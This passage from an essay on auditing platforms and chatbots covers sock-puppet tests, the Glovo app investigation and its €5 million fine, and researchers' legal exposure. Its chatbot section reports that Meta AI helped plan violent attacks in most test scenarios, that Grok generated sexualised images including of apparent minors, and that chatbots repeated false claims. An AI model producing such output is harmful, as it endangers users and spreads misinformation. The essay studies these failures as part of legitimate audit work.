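The Russian case shows that a few tests can disprove a platform's claim or uncover a restriction. TikTok had said that new videos would not appear in Russia, and one properly recorded Sputnik video from May is enough to prove that some did. The researchers had to be sure of the date, the location and the account, but they didn't need a representative sample of Russian users. Likewise, a few dozen empty pages were good evidence of the unannounced block on foreign accounts, which TikTok then confirmed.

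To estimate how many Russians saw banned videos, researchers would need to know how many people followed accounts like Sputnik's and how often TikTok put the new videos in their feeds. Romano told Euronews that his team had found six or seven state-controlled accounts that escaped the upload ban entirely, and that there were probably more. Nobody can turn that count into a percentage without a list of all such accounts. Faddoul told Mozilla that there was no way to study the app quantitatively. Testing in a browser was also a problem because most people use TikTok on their phones. Tracking Exposed ran a separate experiment on whether the browser version could represent the whole platform.

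It also takes far more tests to show that something doesn't happen than to show that it does. If a hundred tests find nothing, the problem could still occur in 3% of cases, and on a platform with 55 million Russian users, 3% is 1.65 million people. Agosti's method is therefore much better at catching a company in a false statement than at showing that its platform has no problem.

### Testing chatbots

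Auditors can test a chatbot in much the same way, by sending it a fixed set of questions and recording the answers. In autumn 2023 AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft's Bing Chat, since renamed Copilot, about elections in Switzerland and in the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals involving candidates. Microsoft promised improvements, but little had changed when the two groups took another sample a month later.

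An error rate of this kind depends heavily on the questions. International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) describes a test in which CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up accounts for two fictional 13-year-olds, in the United States and Ireland, and ran 18 scenarios about planning violent attacks on ten chatbots. This produced 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot if evenly divided. Meta AI complied in 97% of its tests. That is strong evidence that its safeguards failed on these prompts, but it doesn't mean that 97% of teenagers' conversations with Meta AI, or even of those about violence, go wrong.

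AI Forensics came closer to measuring real use in its study of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. It collected about 20,000 images that Grok had made for users and posted publicly between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, rather than writing its own prompts. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. These percentages describe what people were making publicly with Grok on X that week, but they don't cover images generated in private or in other weeks. In mid-January, while regulators in several countries were investigating, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

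Chatbots usually include some randomness in their answers, so asking a question once isn't enough. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 10% of the time, a single test will miss the error nine times out of ten. An auditor would have to ask 22 times for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 20% between two versions of a chatbot, an auditor needs roughly 300 independent answers from each. Repeating one question 300 times would measure the error rate for only that question.

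Companies also replace their models every few months, so an audit can be out of date by the time it appears. The rating company NewsGuard deals with this by repeating its test every quarter. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims then circulating in the news, and found that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Repeated tests can show a trend, but because NewsGuard draws its claims from current news, a lower rate could mean either that the chatbots had improved or that the new claims were easier to spot. An auditor who keeps the same questions avoids this problem, but the companies may train their models on them.

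Results can also depend on how auditors access a system. Developers can reach most chatbots through an API, which makes large tests easy to run, but the website may add its own instructions, filters or search results. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) therefore treated the API and the website as separate systems when examining ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. Agosti's team had found a similar difference between YouTube's API and its website.

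### How far to trust artificial users

Even a well-run test account is unlike a typical user. The six Italian accounts had no friends and scrolled at fixed times every day for eight weeks. Without friends, they were poorly suited to detecting Facebook's shift that January towards posts from friends and family. Leaving out friends made it easier to isolate the effect of likes, but the results could not show how strong that effect is in an ordinary feed.

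One answer is to base the artificial users on real ones. In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this for YouTube in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*. Their bots first watched the videos that real people had watched. Some then continued along the person's actual path, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots following recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of it. A test account that clicks on every recommendation can show where YouTube might lead someone, but without a comparison like this one, it can't show that the person would have watched anything different if left to choose.

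Findings from test accounts also age quickly. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier sock-puppet studies of the platform. They had to adapt the original methods because TikTok and its content had changed, and gaps in the earlier papers made the studies harder to reproduce. They found that the results of one-off audits often held only for a short time. The 2018 Italian study may well have described Facebook accurately in the weeks before that election, but it is poor evidence about Facebook's feed today.

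A platform might treat test accounts differently from ordinary users. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during tests, and a platform that could recognise an auditor's accounts could do something similar. It might also do so unintentionally, because platforms try to limit automated accounts for security reasons. None of the studies by Agosti's teams shows that a platform deliberately deceived its testers, but test accounts alone could hardly rule it out. Records donated by real users offer a partial check, because if their feeds contain the same content the test accounts received, special treatment can't be the whole explanation.

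## Reverse engineering, terms of service and the law

Agosti's clearest success with a regulator involved Glovo, a Spanish delivery company whose couriers, or riders, use the Glovo Couriers app to book shifts and receive orders. Foodinho is its Italian subsidiary. In 2019 some riders in Turin joined a protest and then found that Glovo had suspended their accounts. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*, Tracking Exposed suspected surveillance and retaliation and looked for solid evidence. The fund, which pays for digital rights cases, gave this one €44,500.

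### Inside the couriers' app

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does by inspecting its code, behaviour or network traffic. Agosti and his colleague Gaetano Priori worked on the riders' app with the group that became Reversing.works. In EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, the group says it posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified version of Android and analysed the network traffic. Apps normally encrypt what they send, so a phone's owner can't read it. Someone who controls the operating system can intercept the messages before encryption, or make the app trust a server that decrypts them on the way. Either method shows what each message contains and who receives it.

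The app recorded riders' locations outside working hours and shared them with other companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* names Google and two firms missing from Glovo's privacy policy, Braze and mParticle. Braze sends messages to an app's users, and mParticle combines data about their behaviour. Both received the test courier's phone number, email address and location while the courier was off shift.

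Agosti and Priori also found a value called "rating", which they described as hidden. It did not match the "excellence score" that riders could see and that affected their access to shifts. AlgorithmWatch reported that the hidden rating was active and scored riders' performance. Glovo declined to comment.

A single test phone is better evidence here than a single test account in a study of feeds. Riders install the same app, so if it sends a rider's off-duty location to Braze from one phone, it probably does so from others. It is much harder to establish what a number inside the app means this way.

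### What the inspectors added

In 2022 Tracking Exposed informally warned the Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, which rejected the evidence as too old to use. Reversing.works gathered new evidence in 2023 and sent a technical report that the authority could quickly check.

By then the authority was already investigating Foodinho. Its decision, the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), traces the inquiry to the death of Sebastian Galassi, a rider who had a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. Foodinho deactivated his account, and its system automatically notified him. After press reports, the authority opened the inquiry on its own initiative and sent inspectors in December 2022 and late February 2023.

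On 7 July 2023 the authority received a report about how the app handled riders' data. It added the report to the open inquiry and sent inspectors back on 26 and 27 July. The timing and subject match Reversing.works' report, so that report seems to have widened the case rather than started it. The group claims a crucial role only in the findings about background tracking and undisclosed third parties, though it says it also pointed out other problems.

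In July the inspectors examined Glovo's backend, the servers and databases behind the app. The company told them that Google Maps in the app collected riders' positions even outside their shifts. Glovo's systems received this information, but the company said it didn't use the data. While preparing its written answers, Glovo discovered that a setting for sending riders' precise location to Braze had been permanently switched on. It also found leftover code that might still have been sending data to a Google analytics product the company had stopped using.

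Agosti's argument against self-assessment is mostly about motive. In this case, Foodinho apparently didn't know what its own app was doing, so even an honest self-assessment could have missed the problem unless someone had examined the traffic. The authority counted this against the company when it set the fine. It called Foodinho's conduct seriously negligent because the company said it had been unaware of both the transfers to third parties and the rating, the two matters Agosti and Priori had raised.

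But the inspection did not confirm their suspicion about the rating. Glovo first said it didn't know what the value meant. It later explained that the value was left over from an old version of the app and that since 2021 the system had given every rider the same 4.5. The inspectors queried the backend and saw 4.5. If Glovo's explanation is right, the "hidden rating" did not distinguish between riders, and comparing several riders' phones might have revealed this.

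The inspectors also found a database table of ratings, calculated from customers' feedback, that included riders in Italy. Glovo said it used the ratings only in countries where riders worked under a different model. An outsider testing the app could hardly have found that table, let alone checked how Glovo used it.

Inspectors obtained other information that reverse engineering the app was unlikely to provide. In Florence, the excellence score was based 45% on the number of deliveries, 33% on customers' feedback, 17% on work in high-demand slots and 5% on missed shifts. Foodinho's records showed 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocked ones in 2022. The authority counted 321 people who could open a live map of riders' positions.

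On 13 November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million. The fine covered about a dozen groups of violations, including the transfers to third parties, facial recognition without a valid legal basis and automated decisions without adequate human review. Nobody can say how much of the fine is due to the outsiders' evidence, but their influence is easier to see in the authority's orders that Foodinho switch off GPS tracking when the app was in the background and check what data it exchanged with third parties.

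Foodinho chose not to contest the corrective measures, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. The company said it would pay the reduced fine, which is half the full amount under Italian data protection law. The authority gave it another 90 days to make the changes.

### Is litigation too slow?

In May 2023, before the July inspection, Agosti wrote that litigation was too slow a way to hold platforms to account. The Glovo case partly supports this, since more than three years passed between the first technical findings in 2021 and the fine. But the company fixed the Braze setting on 22 August 2023, 46 days after the authority received the July report, so regulators can apparently get an app changed long before they issue a decision. Other transfers continued, and in its decision the authority complained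 that Foodinho had promised technical audits but had neither carried out nor scheduled any.

Cases that went to court took longer. The authority had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, after an inspection in July 2019. A Milan court annulled that fine in April 2022, and Italy's highest court overturned the annulment in September 2023. The fine became final only because Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court.

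Trade unions had a similar experience. In June 2023 a court in Palermo gave Foodinho 15 days to tell three unions how its automated systems worked, including how much weight each factor had. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a manual by one of those unions, records that in December 2025 the court found the company still hadn't disclosed the weights behind riders' scores. By then the weights for Florence were public in the privacy authority's decision. The court also said the unions needed only the weights and how the factors interacted, not the mathematical formula.

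Evidence can disappear in the meantime. Four riders are suing Foodinho in Milan over their employment status and pay from 2019 to 2025. LaPresse (2026) reported in January that Glovo's general manager for Italy had told the court that the company had deleted riders' shift data on the instructions of its privacy officer. The deletions began in May 2025, and the judge had asked for those records. The riders' lawyers called the explanation implausible. The privacy authority had ordered Foodinho to justify how long it kept data, but LaPresse does not connect the deletion to that order. The riders now need other records of their work, which is a practical argument for outsiders to keep independent records.

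### What an auditor can get into trouble for

In their 2023 talk *Mobile reverse engineering to empower the gig economy workers and labor unions*, Agosti and Priori encouraged unions and activists across Europe to repeat their investigation. The Glovo decision gives little guidance on whether they may legally do so, because the authority based its findings on its own inspection rather than on the traffic that Reversing.works had captured. Several laws could apply, and a method that is safe under one may breach another.

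The most common problem is platforms' terms of service, which often forbid scraping and false accounts. Many also forbid reverse engineering. Breaking these terms isn't normally a crime, but the company can close the researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025) that such claims have historically been less common in the EU than in the United States, where a single warning letter can end a project.

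A platform's warning was enough to end an audit in Germany too. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch began studying Instagram with a browser extension that about 1,500 volunteers installed. Its early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the group that the project broke its terms on automated data collection and breached the GDPR. AlgorithmWatch took Facebook's mention of a "more formal engagement" as a threat. It ended the project that July because it couldn't risk a lawsuit against such a large company, so no court considered Facebook's claims.

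Computer misuse law is more frightening because it can lead to prosecution, but it covers less of what auditors do. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise serious cases of access that bypass a security measure. Under its preamble, breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. Reading public pages or the traffic on one's own phone is very different from breaking into a server. Using someone else's password or getting around a technical block is riskier, and national laws differ.

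EU copyright law lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract can't remove that right. Decompiling, which means turning the program back into something close to its source code, is legal only for narrower purposes, such as making other software work with it. Capturing an app's traffic is therefore easier to defend under copyright law than decompiling the app. A company could still argue that someone who signed up as a courier under false pretences was never a lawful user.

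Scraping also raises the issue of database rights, which protect a company's investment in a collection of data against anyone who extracts a substantial part of it. EU copyright law has an exception for research organisations that mine data they can lawfully access, and contracts can't override it. In *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Keller points out that this is circular, because a platform can reply that its terms, or its blocking of the researcher's IP address, made the access unlawful.

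### The platforms' privacy argument

The GDPR is the hardest of these laws for auditors to dismiss, and Agosti's group relied on it against Glovo. A feed donated by a volunteer contains posts by friends and strangers who haven't consented. An auditor who stores names, faces or political opinions from those posts has legal duties towards those people, just as the platform does. Researchers can often rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent as the lawful basis for using personal data. But they must collect only what they need and keep it secure, and data about politics or health, for example, has extra protection. Agosti's Facebook extension reduced the problem by leaving out the content of posts that weren't public.

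Platforms can cite a good example of what can go wrong. Around 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Most of these people had never heard of the quiz, and Kogan's academic post did not protect them.

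In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. It cited a privacy order that the US Federal Trade Commission had imposed after the scandal. An official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

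Kogan had obtained the data through Facebook's official API, so the scandal is a much better argument for requiring safeguards, whoever grants access, than for relying on a company's permission to keep people safe. AlgorithmWatch cited its own safeguards in its reply to Facebook, saying that its server had immediately deleted the data about other users and that anyone could check this in the published code. Keller gives the example of a study of healthcare fraud that scrapes a Facebook group for cancer patients but discards identifying details and irrelevant posts. She also quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, who warned that companies may not "escape accountability… on the pretext of safeguarding the rights of others".

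Safeguards also limit what an auditor can check. Deleting names protects people but can make it impossible to tell whether a platform treated particular accounts differently. Keller notes that if researchers honour every request to delete a post, people acting in bad faith can remove their own posts from the evidence.

### What the Digital Services Act protects

The DSA's answer is in Article 40, which gives researchers two main routes to data from the largest platforms and search engines:

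| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the service shows publicly | Data the company holds internally |
| Researchers | Non-commercial researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers at universities and similar research organisations |
| Approval | The law sets out no vetting procedure | National regulators vet each project |
| Subject | Systemic risks in the EU | Those risks and the platform's measures against them |

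Article 40(12) is closer to what Agosti wants. Researchers who use it must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and collect no more than their project needs. AI Forensics could plausibly meet these conditions. Keller adds that researchers and platforms still disagree about whether a platform may decide who qualifies. If platforms may decide, this route also depends on their permission.

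The article doesn't mention scraping, but the European Commission has treated it as a required form of access, both in its case against X and in commitments it accepted from the shopping site AliExpress. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it concluded that, by banning scraping in its terms, X had failed to give qualified researchers access to public data. The other two grounds were X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access.

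This weakens the kind of argument Facebook used against AlgorithmWatch, at least for projects that qualify, because a platform can't easily use its own terms to cancel a legal duty. Keller and other scholars think Article 40(12) must also protect researchers from some legal claims, but the exact extent is uncertain. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against X two years before the fine. It also says it won't settle individual disputes about access to public data and will only look for signs of systemic infringement.

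The methods Agosti's teams used fit the article unevenly:

- **Fake accounts:** The article doesn't mention them. Verfassungsblog carries Keller's argument that posts should still count as public if anyone can create an account and see them. That would help with the data, but it wouldn't necessarily excuse a false identity, and a feed that the platform personalises for one account is a harder case than a public post.
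- **Data donation:** Volunteers can share their own records without Article 40, but the auditor still has duties towards the other people in those records.
- **App analysis:** Messages between an app and its servers are probably not "publicly accessible" in the platform's interface, so researchers have to rely on software and copyright law instead.

Article 40 would not have helped the Glovo investigation, because Glovo isn't one of the very large platforms it covers and it wasn't written mainly for risks like tracking workers through an app. Reversing.works continues to call for specific legal protection for reverse engineering. Keller warns on Verfassungsblog that researchers may also drop good projects that fall outside the DSA, because projects within it may more easily get funding and a university ethics board's approval.

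American researchers have no equivalent of Article 40, but they have won some protection in court. Christian Sandvig, whose list of audit methods Agosti's teams built on, and other researchers challenged the main US computer misuse law. Their planned test accounts would have broken websites' terms, but in 2020 a federal judge held that this alone was not a crime under that law. Companies could still sue for breach of contract.

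In 2023 X sued the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, which had used scraped posts in reports about hate speech on X. The company claimed tens of millions of dollars, mainly for advertising it said it had lost. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The judge did not rule that scraping X was lawful, and a company that sued over the cost of the scraping, rather than over what the researchers published, might have a stronger case.
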